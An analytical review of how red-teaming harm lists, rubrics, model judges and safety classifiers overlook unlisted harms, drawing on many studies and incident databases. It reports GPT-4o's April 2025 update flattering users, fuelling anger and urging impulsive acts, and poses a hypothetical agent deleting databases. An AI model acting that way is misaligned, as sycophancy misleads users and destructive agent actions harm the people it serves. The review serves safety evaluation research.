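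Participants at DEF CON spent far more time on personal data, passwords and mathematics than Anthropic's crowdworkers did, so a public event can cover subjects that another exercise hardly touches. The organisers' challenges and the kind of people who attend a hacker conference may each explain some of the difference. But DEF CON participants spent as little time on advice, software and image analysis as participants in the other two exercises, so opening an exercise to the public evidently doesn't make it resemble ordinary use.

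Participants can still contribute knowledge that the organisers lack. In KAIST's exercise, people with experience of stereotypes in South Korea tested how chatbots talk about the country's regional universities. An international taxonomy could easily leave out stereotypes of this kind. In *STAR*, members of the group targeted by the attack judged that the model had broken the rule in 45 percent of dialogues, compared with 30 percent for other people.

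After each dialogue in *STAR*, the red-teamer also recorded whether the chatbot had broken any rule in the policy besides the assigned one. However, the formal ratings covered only the assigned rule, and the extra question did not cover harms outside the policy.

### A much finer list

Dividing the list more finely can also widen a search. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, started with eight broad categories and used GPT-4 to help divide them into 71 themes, 274 groups and 2,255 specific terms. They modelled this structure on an earlier list of nearly 600 terms for demographic groups, which researchers use to test for bias. A language model then wrote about 128,000 test questions, choosing terms to spread the questions evenly over the list.

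Some of the questions implied a risk without asking for anything harmful. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is "I feel like my life is hopeless", which a tester looking only for criminal requests would probably never try. The extra detail also showed that safety varied by category. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, scored 96 out of 100 for safety on crime but only 76 on environmental and social ethics.

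The finer list still depends on its eight broad categories, which Zhang and colleagues took from their own experience with language models and from earlier research. They found that GPT-4 was particularly good at listing similar concepts within a topic. This helps fill in a named category, but a harm outside all eight can still be missing from the 2,255 terms. Covering the terms equally is also unrealistic, since some harms are much more common than others.

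In a later experiment by Feffer and colleagues, more specific instructions lowered attack success in two of the three domains. This is compatible with the result from Zhang and colleagues, who were trying to cover more cases rather than make each attempt succeed. A developer might reasonably use a detailed list to find neglected areas and broad instructions to explore them.

### Categories taken from earlier datasets

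Testers may inherit their harm categories rather than choose them. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who work with datasets of red-team prompts, of whom twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Those who built on earlier datasets often adopted the definitions of harm along with the prompts. Several started from AdvBench or BeaverTails, two widely used collections, and one of them therefore worked within BeaverTails' 14 categories.

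Some also filtered their data with automatic safety classifiers, which brought in another set of categories. A harm missing from an early dataset or classifier can therefore be missing from later tests too. If two benchmarks share a source, their agreement on which harms to list is little evidence that the list is complete.

The interviewees also chose which parts of the lists to use. One used mostly prompts about illegal acts and considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels didn't match his understanding of the law. A team building a dataset about social stigmas from scratch made similar choices. It asked people for examples and read research papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

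One interviewee called a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in its taxonomy. By that standard, a dataset can be representative even if its taxonomy leaves out half of all harms. Large datasets may also be less varied than their size suggests. Another interviewee said that BeaverTails has more than 100 harmful actions, but that most are reworded versions of the same few.

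Red-teamers can also collect the behaviour first and name the harms afterwards. One interviewee gathered online forum discussions in which users described their attempts to misuse a chatbot, then sorted the attempts into six types. Another defined 22 categories before testing started. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that fixed categories make a test more systematic but can miss unexpected harms, while categories drawn from the data can include these harms but depend more on the researcher's judgment. Even the forum data covers only harms that users were trying to cause, or at least thought worth discussing.

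None of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming, and 19 studied only single exchanges with a model. Harms that need specialist knowledge or a long conversation may therefore be missing from many of these datasets. Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so large AI companies may well red-team differently.

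### Fixing the listed harms first

Developers also use lists to decide what to fix. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming at companies, universities and government projects in China. It says that defenders who know a taxonomy in advance often strengthen the system against the listed patterns before the test. Red-teamers who use the same taxonomy will then find fewer problems, even if the system is no safer against anything the taxonomy leaves out.

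This is Ren and colleagues' interpretation, not a finding that many interviewees reported. Their example is an expert on a government project whose manager told the red team to use their imagination, because engineers would already have blocked any strategy documented online. The manager was talking about ways to attack a system, not kinds of harm. The instruction could even help red-teamers find omitted harms if it made them look somewhere new, though it could also leave supposedly fixed problems untested.

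The interviews give clearer examples of lists narrowing a search. At a social media company, four people each monitored part of a keyword list for a chatbot that commented on users' posts, and their discussions stayed within their assigned words. The expert on the government project had a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat the terms. A test like this can't detect a harmful answer that contains none of the listed words.

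Familiarity with a system can also narrow the search. One interviewee said that red-teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults in that training and become less creative. Late testing may add to the problem. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began only after the software was built, when discovering a new kind of harm could require expensive changes and delay the release.

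Zhang and colleagues' scores offer a rough, indirect check on whether safety work favours particular categories. Two of the models they tested, Llama-2-7B-Chat and a version of Alpaca, were built on Llama-2-7B. Meta had trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for safety and red-teamed it, while the Alpaca model had no safety training.

| Category | Alpaca | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Share of the gap to 100 that closed |
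|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and illegality | 37 | 96 | 94% |
| Professional advice | 64 | 78 | 40% |
| Environmental and social ethics | 66 | 76 | 30% |

A developer who measured only crime would have seen nearly all of the problem disappear, even though most of the shortfall in the other two categories remained. Being on the developer's list can't fully explain this uneven improvement, because Meta's risk areas for Llama 2 included unqualified advice as well as crime. Crime may be easier to fix because refusing a criminal request is usually safe, while answering a medical question safely often requires knowing some medicine.

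## How rubrics, judges and safety classifiers handle harms they do not list

A red-teamer may find a harm that nobody asked them to look for, but that harm counts toward the attack success rate only if the grader flags it. The grader may be a person with a checklist, a language model with a written policy in its prompt, or a classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Many companies also run classifiers in their products as guardrails, which screen users' requests and the system's responses.

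### How the list reaches the grader

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics that range from a single overall judgment to a series of yes-or-no questions. A human or model grader who gives an overall judgment can mark a response down for any fault, but one who answers 12 yes-or-no questions can't record a fault outside those questions unless the form also asks whether anything else is wrong.

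A safety classifier's list of harms mainly determines its training examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware, describes a classifier whose developers wrote 46 policies, 29 of them about harmful content, and divided them into 2,940 subcategories. They then generated examples for each subcategory and paired every harmful example with a harmless one that used similar vocabulary, producing about 1.26 million prompts in total. A harm outside the 2,940 subcategories has no examples of its own, so the classifier can catch it only if it resembles a listed harm.

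Practical decisions can remove more harms. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges 12 standard hazards into seven labels, partly because there is too little public data on some of them. It leaves out elections and disinformation because that part of the standard is still unstable. *STAR-1* (2025), a safety training set separate from Google DeepMind's *STAR* exercise, has a model sort harmful instructions into eight categories and "Other", then drops everything in "Other". This removes harmless and disputed requests, as intended, but it would also remove a clearly harmful request that fits none of the eight categories.

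### What radiologists miss

People can overlook an obvious fault because they are looking for a different one, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 did not report it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

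*The Invisible Breast Cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether radiologists miss signs of a real disease when they are looking for a different one. Fifty radiologists checked scans for lung cancer, and 66 percent missed a breast mass about 9 centimetres across on the final scan. In a separate follow-up study, 30 radiologists looked for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3 percent missed the mass. The comparison between the two studies isn't randomised, but the difference is very large.

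These results suggest that a human grader with a narrow rubric could miss a harm that the same person would easily notice with a broader one. The effect may well be weaker for AI outputs, because graders usually read a whole response instead of scanning an image for small spots.

### Deleting one rule from a model judge's prompt

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a comparable test on language models. They took examples that broke a rule in a written policy, deleted only that rule, and had the models judge the examples again. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, then labeled 64 percent of them safe, or 82 percent with step-by-step reasoning switched on. DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail built to apply whatever policy a user supplies, labeled 36 percent safe.

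Li and colleagues count "safe" as the correct answer here because the remaining rules no longer forbid the content. That makes sense for a company that wants a judge to enforce only its own policy. But in an estimate of total risk, a harm can go uncounted just because the prompt leaves out a line. DynaGuard was the worst of the three at following the shortened policy, so it would have caught the most omitted harms.

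The deletion may not explain all of these "safe" verdicts. Even with the full policy, the models had F1 scores of only 27, 55 and 57. The F1 score, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, combines precision (P, the share of flags that are correct) with recall (R, the share of harmful items that the grader flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Models with such low scores probably missed some violations when the policy still included the rule. When the researchers deleted the whole policy, the models classified nearly everything as safe, so all three scores fell below 6.

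Adding rules can make judges more accurate. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system in which model judges look up written policies before they decide. On one benchmark, the system's accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points when it could look up OpenAI's usage policies as well as those of MLCommons.

### Removing a harm from a classifier's training data

A more direct test of omission is to train a classifier without examples of a harm and see whether it flags that harm. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) did this with a small classifier called LEG in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. They trained one version on a full collection of prompts and another on the same collection with four randomly chosen topics removed.

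In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested probes, which are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activity instead of its text. Fomin compared leaving out one dataset at a time with leaving out a whole family of similar datasets. The families are based on type of attack, not type of harm, and include jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and indirect injections (instructions hidden in emails or web pages).

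| Missing from the training data | Score with related examples in training | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| *LEG (F1)* | | |
| Violence | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| *Probes (percent correct)* | | |
| Indirect injections | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |

Most scores barely changed, but one in each study fell sharply. An omitted harm can therefore be almost as easy to catch as a named one, or much harder, and the classifier's average score does not show which.

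If the copyright topic contains only harmful prompts, recall fell more than F1 did. No flag can then be a false alarm, so precision is 1 and F1 = 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. An F1 of 87.3 means that the classifier caught 77 percent of the copyright prompts, and 62.2 means that it caught only 45 percent. Catching 24 and then 14 out of 31 prompts would produce these scores, so the topic may be very small. Islam and Surdeanu also refer to the 62.2 as accuracy, in which case the classifier would have caught 62 percent. They consider the result reasonable for a topic the classifier had never seen.

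Similar topics that stayed in the training data may explain some of the successes. When the researchers removed disinformation, they kept a separate topic about causing material harm through misinformation. Copyright had no such closely related topic. LEG also starts from a language model that has already learned about violence and fraud from ordinary text, and removing training prompts doesn't undo that. A truly new harm might be missing from both the training prompts and the ordinary text.

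The probe missed more than half of the direct harmful requests, including plain requests for help obtaining illegal firearms. Its training data still contained jailbreaks, some of which used role play to ask for equally dangerous things. The probe may have learned to detect the role play more than the danger. Fomin found that another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6 percent accuracy, so the probe had plenty of clues of this kind to learn from.

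Detectors can perform much worse on a new dataset even when no harm was deliberately removed from their training data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that scored about 99 percent on data similar to their training data caught between 0 and 42 percent of the prompts in two other collections of harmful requests. The researchers question whether such probes detect harmfulness or just learn misleading patterns in their training data. Detectors of harmful memes have a similar problem. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026), one detector's F1 score fell from 80.8 on its own dataset to 47.3 and 49.8 on two others.

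LEG's test is fairly easy. The removed topics were new to the classifier, but the test prompts came from the same collection as its training data and presumably had a similar style. Harms omitted in practice may differ from the training data in both topic and style.

### Uneven results across domains

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 existing guardrails in eight domains, using more than 100,000 examples based on over 150 policy documents. The table shows F1 scores for four of them: two versions of Meta's LlamaGuard and one guardrail each from IBM and Microsoft.

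| Guardrail | Messaging | Finance | EU AI Act | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 2 | 49.7 | 64.6 | 47.8 | 88.0 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 5.3 | 83.5 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 67.9 | 85.0 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

LlamaGuard 4 is good at detecting cybersecurity threats, but it caught only 3.8 percent of the harmful examples involving risks under the EU AI Act, compared with 53.4 percent for LlamaGuard 2. If a developer switched from LlamaGuard 2 to LlamaGuard 4 to judge the outputs of an unchanged system, the number of violations correctly flagged in this domain would fall by 93 percent.

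Having a category with the right name isn't always enough. LlamaGuard 4's 14 categories include privacy, but its F1 score on the EU's data protection law was only 6.0. The category's published definition, reproduced in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, may explain the low score. It covers responses that contain sensitive, nonpublic personal information, while the law also restricts how organisations collect and use such information.

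Kang and colleagues compared finished products that differ in size and training as well as in their categories, so we can't tell from their results how much of each gap is due to the list. They also generated their examples with language models, and real violations may be easier or harder to catch. Still, a low violation rate measured by a single guardrail is weak evidence of safety in a domain where nobody has tested that guardrail. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) similarly suggests that attack success on image generators may appear low in niche categories because detectors had too few training examples to recognise the harm.

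### A mechanism that different harms share

There is also evidence that results for named harms can be informative about omitted ones. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that models rely on some of the same parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to produce quite different kinds of harmful response.

The researchers first collected harmful responses from a jailbroken model. They then gave each weight W a score,

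score = W × ∂L/∂W,

where L is lower when the model is more likely to give the harmful response. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the response less likely. They took the weights with the most strongly negative scores, kept any that were important for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. This changed at most about one weight in 100,000 but greatly reduced harmful responses, even under strong jailbreaks, while most other abilities remained largely intact.

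To test whether harms share these weights, Orgad and colleagues selected weights using one type of harm and measured how removing them affected another. They left out prompts that belonged to both types, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights for malware also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably, while the weights for harmful responses had almost no overlap with those for trivia questions.

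This makes it more plausible that a fix for named harms will also reduce omitted ones, at least those that resemble the five familiar types in the study. Developers usually train models to refuse such requests, and the harmful weights were easiest to separate in models with this training. A harm that no developer has trained a model to refuse may not depend on the same weights. The study also shows only that the weights are necessary for many harmful responses, not that they are sufficient.

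Harms that share a mechanism do not necessarily occur equally often. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared harm categories that each made up less than 5 percent of the safety training data with more common categories.

| | Harmful responses after standard training | After training in stages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare categories | 29.7% | 7.5% | −75% |
| Common categories | 16.5% | 4.4% | −73% |

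The percentage improvement was almost the same in both groups, but the rare categories had a rate of harm 1.7 times as high. Someone who knew only the common categories could have predicted the improvement in the rare ones quite well, but would have badly underestimated their rate of harm. The gap could be wider for an omitted harm, because these categories were only rare. Improvements don't always carry over so evenly. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the safer of two related models was far ahead on crime but only slightly ahead on environmental and social ethics.

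Moreover, the shared mechanism is involved in producing harmful text rather than recognising it. After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights, models could still identify harmful requests and explain the risks. The finding is therefore poor evidence that a classifier trained on named harms will recognise omitted ones. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) gives more direct evidence. Its probes for many subtypes of harm shared a lot of structure, which should help them generalise. But when combined and tested on 100 new harmful prompts, the probes worked well only in the middle layers of one model and classified too many prompts as safe in another.

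Some harms involve no harmful request. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* describes five invented conversations in which a child hints at or reports abuse. In one, the child asks for help with homework and mentions being hurt. The researchers tried the conversations on six consumer chatbots in August 2026. None of the 30 responses included the kind of open follow-up question that experts in interviewing children recommend.

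All six chatbots did recognise the harm when a child described the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret, perhaps because that request resembles ones they normally refuse. In the homework conversation, the child asks for nothing that a model should refuse, so better refusals would not help. The researchers did not compare these chatbots with any whose developers had named this harm, so it is unclear how much naming it would improve the responses.

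### Criteria that never reach the rubric

People who write rubrics often think of more criteria than they keep. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) studied this in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, using rubrics for legal due diligence, the checks lawyers carry out before a business deal. For each task, a language model read the documents and generated a long list of criteria, which the researchers compared with a rubric by senior experts. On four new tasks, the full list covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria, but the 60 top-ranked criteria covered only 34.9%.

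The shortened list missed 65.1% of what the experts wanted, and about four fifths of what it missed had been on the full list. A better choice of 60 criteria could have covered everything the full list did, but the researchers could identify that choice only by looking at the experts' rubric. Their ranking method favoured criteria that resembled many others on the list, so it ranked several versions of common concerns high and unusual concerns low.

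A team that brainstorms possible harms and keeps the ones that come up most often could easily make the same mistake. The study also suggests how to build a better list. Searching the documents in a new way, for instance by following each company or person from one document to the next, raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the same way as before added at most 1.5. These figures come from legal work, and the researchers used a language model to decide which criteria matched without checking its decisions against human ones. The experts may also have overlooked things.

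Some criteria occur to people only after they have seen the outputs. In 2024, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues described this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine practitioners who used a tool called EvalGen to write criteria for model judges. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also led them to add criteria and reinterpret existing ones, which the researchers called criteria drift. A rubric written before testing will therefore probably omit some faults that its author would want to count. If the author adds one halfway through, the earlier outputs need regrading, or that fault will seem to have become more common.

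In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this kind of revision for spreadsheet tasks. Their system compares attempts at a task and looks for differences that no criterion covers. In one example, a rubric that checks only the totals gives two attempts the same grade, even though only one uses formulas that will update when the data changes.

Rubrics that a model wrote from the task description alone passed 42.6 percent of 312 wrong outputs, and the *RubricCraft* rubrics passed 29.5 percent. The *RubricCraft* system also had information about the correct solution, so looking at attempts may account for only part of the improvement. Comparing attempts also can't reveal a fault they all share. Hasanbeig and colleagues found cases in which their system revised a rubric to accept a mistake that all three models had made. A red team that builds its rubric from the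 outputs of similar AI systems could have the same problem.

### Harms under the wrong heading

A grader can also flag a harm that the taxonomy omits but file it under one that it lists. The total is then correct, but the category figures are not. Suppose a test of an AI agent turns up 60 cases of fraud and 40 deleted databases, and the taxonomy lists fraud but not deleted databases. If the grader files the deletions under fraud, the report will show 100 cases of fraud and no deleted databases.

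| What the judge does with the 40 deletions | Reported as fraud | Reported as "none of these" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls them safe | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Files them under fraud | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Says that no category fits | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If the judge labels the deletions as fraud, nothing in the report falls outside the taxonomy, and a reader may conclude that the taxonomy is complete. The mistake also distorts later results. If the developer then prevents 90 percent of the fraud, 6 real cases remain, but the next report shows 46 because it still counts the 40 deletions. The fix appears to have cut fraud by only 54 percent, so the developer may keep working on fraud while the deletions continue.

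*ProGuard* (Yu, Li et al., 2025) measured how often models make this mistake. It randomly removed half the categories from several taxonomies and asked models whether each harmful example fitted any that remained. Across seven test sets, F1 scores for recognising that no category fitted ranged from 15 to 43 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 32 to 57 for GPT-4o-mini. Both models tended to assign examples to one of the remaining categories even when none fitted.

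The same two models averaged F1 scores of about 90 when separating safe text prompts from unsafe ones, so a model can be good at flagging harm and still bad at identifying it as a new kind. Both models are old, and current ones may do better.

Yu and colleagues also trained their own guardrail, ProGuard, on taxonomies with randomly missing categories. They rewarded it for recognising when the right category was missing and for suggesting a suitable name. The larger version scored between 57 and 68 on the same test. Developers could run this kind of check on any judge before relying on its category figures, by hiding a known category and counting how many of its examples the judge labels "none of these".

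## What real incidents show about harms missing from taxonomies

Researchers who hide a category from a classifier have to pick a harm they already know about, but real incidents can involve harms that nobody anticipated. The ideal study would compare every harm that followed a release with the list the developer had tested against, but outsiders seldom know exactly what a developer tested. Most studies therefore compare incidents with published taxonomies, or run safety tools on them afterwards. OpenAI did, however, describe its tests of one update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT.

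### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it went too far to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

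None of OpenAI's launch tests for the model tracked sycophancy. Standard question sets measured mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also checked answers on sensitive topics such as suicide and health. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress. Internal experts also spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions by measures such as thumbs-up ratings.

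OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, had a section against sycophancy. But the launch tests omitted it, so anyone who judged their coverage by reading the Model Spec would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI tested for sycophancy before launch.

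Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test scores and an A/B test in which users seemed to like the model. It chose to launch, and later called that the wrong decision.

Besides going undetected in the A/B test, sycophancy may have raised the model's score, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI suspects something similar happened in training, where a new reward based on users' ratings helped weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

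By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process, which closes this one gap. OpenAI also said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence was testers' impressions, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. These two changes could help with harms that nobody has named yet.

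This is the company's own account, and hindsight may have made the testers' remarks seem clearer than they were. It includes no count of people harmed and can't show that a poor sycophancy score would have stopped the launch. But a score would at least have expressed the testers' unease as a number that the company could compare with its other results.

### Running safety tools on recorded failures

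Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, asked whether existing safety tools would have caught past failures. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported AI failures), social media and the news. They kept the 68 text conversations that were at least largely public, were supported by credible evidence and could harm the organisation running the chatbot. They then wrote a corrected, safe version of each.

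Ten hazard categories were derived from the incidents, and a conversation could fall into more than one. Misinformation accounted for over a third of the incidents. Replies that didn't fit the conversation made up about 10 percent, as did cases of users manipulating a company's chatbot, for instance into making promises it had no authority to make.

Le Jeune and colleagues then ran ten moderation systems on the conversations. For comparison, they gave three general-purpose models the ten categories and asked them to judge the same conversations. The table shows six of the ten systems and all three models.

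| System | Unsafe conversations flagged (of 68) | Safe versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| LlamaGuard with PromptGuard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LangchainEval | 47 | 8 |
| LLMGuard | 52 | 35 |
| *Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the categories* | 51 | 2 |
| *Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the categories* | 60 | 3 |
| *GPT-4o, given the categories* | 61 | 5 |

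Seven of the ten systems caught half of the unsafe conversations or fewer. LLMGuard caught the most, at 76 percent, but also flagged about half of the safe versions. (The counts are a better guide here than the published "false positive rates", which divide false alarms by all flagged conversations instead of by the 68 safe ones.)

The general-purpose models' better results may not be due to the list of categories. These models also received whole conversations, while most of the moderation systems evaluated single messages or only the latest turn. They may also have had enough knowledge to detect false claims. To isolate the list's effect, someone would have to run the same model on the same conversations with and without the ten categories.

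Some of the misses also reflect a different definition of harm. *RealHarm* takes the point of view of the company running the chatbot, so its categories include sarcasm that damages a brand. A content filter can miss such sarcasm and still work as intended. Misinformation is a more serious omission, because it was the most common hazard and can mislead people no matter who runs the system.

### Harms that a test of outputs can't see

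In the *RealHarm* incidents, something was wrong with what the chatbot said. In many other incidents, the system did what its user asked, or gave a series of replies that each looked harmless.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Two team members coded the incidents independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Each incident got one code for harm to the individual, one for harm to society and one for the failure most directly involved.

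| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, governance and context | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

In 2023, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a commercial app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the pictures never used the app, so no safeguard aimed at users could have protected them. In another case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of attachment to a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that a conversation can end in harm like this even if no single message breaks a rule, so a judge that grades one response at a time may miss it.

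The failure shares are provisional because the coders' agreement on failures, measured on a sample of 150 incidents, was 0.67, below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Jiao and colleagues also ran no benchmarks, although their title suggests they did. They found that most of these incidents had a main cause outside the model, so model tests would probably have missed them, but they didn't check whether the systems involved had passed any.

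*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for people of all ages. Two of the researchers coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, assigning each up to two harms and as many causes as applied. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, and most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. Only 19 involved a model that was vulnerable to adversarial prompting, the weakness that red-teamers usually test for. Some of the malicious users presumably didn't need adversarial prompts, because the tool was built to make convincing images or voices.

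### How many of these harms were new?

Incidents reveal very few harms that no taxonomy had already named. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues started from a combination of earlier taxonomies and ended with 41 harms, only one of which was new to the literature they had reviewed. They called it "overburdening ecosystems", giving the example of magazines that closed their online submissions because of a flood of poor AI-written stories.

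For *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026), Kong built a taxonomy from five guides by child-safety and psychology organisations, then searched two incident databases for anything the guides had left out. Again, most of the 90 relevant incidents fitted categories the guides already named. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), three annotators applied a list of harms to 100 real chatbot conversations and used "other" for only 4 of the 111 problems they marked, or 3.6 percent.

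These are the best results in this literature for the completeness of harm lists, but they probably overstate it. Kong's final taxonomy has only six categories, such as "mental health" and "privacy", and almost anything fits under headings that broad. People with a list in front of them may also stretch a named category to fit a new harm, as the models in *ProGuard* did when the right category was missing. The list in *Safety Nudges* deliberately excludes harms that nobody could establish from a single conversation, such as lost jobs.

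Researchers who begin with affected people tend to find more gaps. For *DisaBench* (2026), more than 100 people with disabilities took part in workshops and tested AI models alongside red-teamers. They identified harms such as being told to hide a disability and getting worse answers after mentioning one. A grader without knowledge of the particular disability could miss some of these harms. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a taxonomy from Reddit posts and found specific everyday harms that expert lists merge or leave out.

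Jiao and colleagues found that adult categories could not adequately describe several kinds of harm to children. Three of the types they added (sexualisation, sexual exploitation and compulsive use) account for 526 incidents, or 43 percent of those coded for individual harm. Adult taxonomies would still have caught many of these cases under broader headings, but with less detail, which matters to a tester who has to write prompts from a heading.

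A combined list of harms from the whole literature is also far longer than the list behind any one test, so a system can pass a test that omits a harm researchers already know about, as happened with sycophancy.

Kong's second experiment shows that safety classifiers can miss many harms even after experts have named them in guidance. Kong used 13 real incidents in education to generate 65 unsafe prompts, and three versions of Llama Guard each caught only 48 to 51 percent of them. Over half of the prompts were about cheating, which the classifiers' makers may never have meant them to catch.

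### What developers write down

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared incidents with the risks that developers describe. They collected 461,181 model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections contained only the site's template or a pointer to another card. About 2 percent of all cards described an actual risk. Ninety-six percent of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so developers seem to reuse lists of risks, much as red-teamers reuse categories from old datasets.

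Rao and colleagues reduced 37,401 mentions of risk in the cards to a catalogue of 2,863 risks by removing duplicates. To see whether developers' attention matched real harm, they compared all the mentions, including duplicates, with 967 risks from an earlier version of Slattery and colleagues' AI Risk Repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories, five of which appear here.

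| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15 percent of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook these harms, though the evidence is much stronger for developers. In one model card, the developer of a video generator warned that it "outputs realistic faces", which hints at deepfake scams without naming them. Some of these omissions may be reasonable, since a developer describes one model at a time and many models are of little use to a fraudster.

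The gap in malicious use between the incidents and the researchers' risks is only 5 percentage points, and the sorting method could explain much of it. People sorted the researchers' risks, while GPT-4o sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues checked GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, it put 32 of the 967 under malicious use when the human coders had not. If it did the same with the incidents, that would raise the share of incidents under malicious use by about 3 points, minus any it wrongly left out.

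Comparing a harm's share of a taxonomy with its share of incidents also measures emphasis, not omission. A taxonomy that gives fraud one line out of 50 has named it, even if fraud causes a fifth of all incidents. Emphasis could still affect how many tests a harm gets.

### Benchmarks for agents

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 safety tests for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks instead of just answering. The tests were published between April 2023 and March 2026. None of their results had been checked against data on real incidents. Only five tests ran agents on live systems or in containers, which are isolated setups where agents use real tools.

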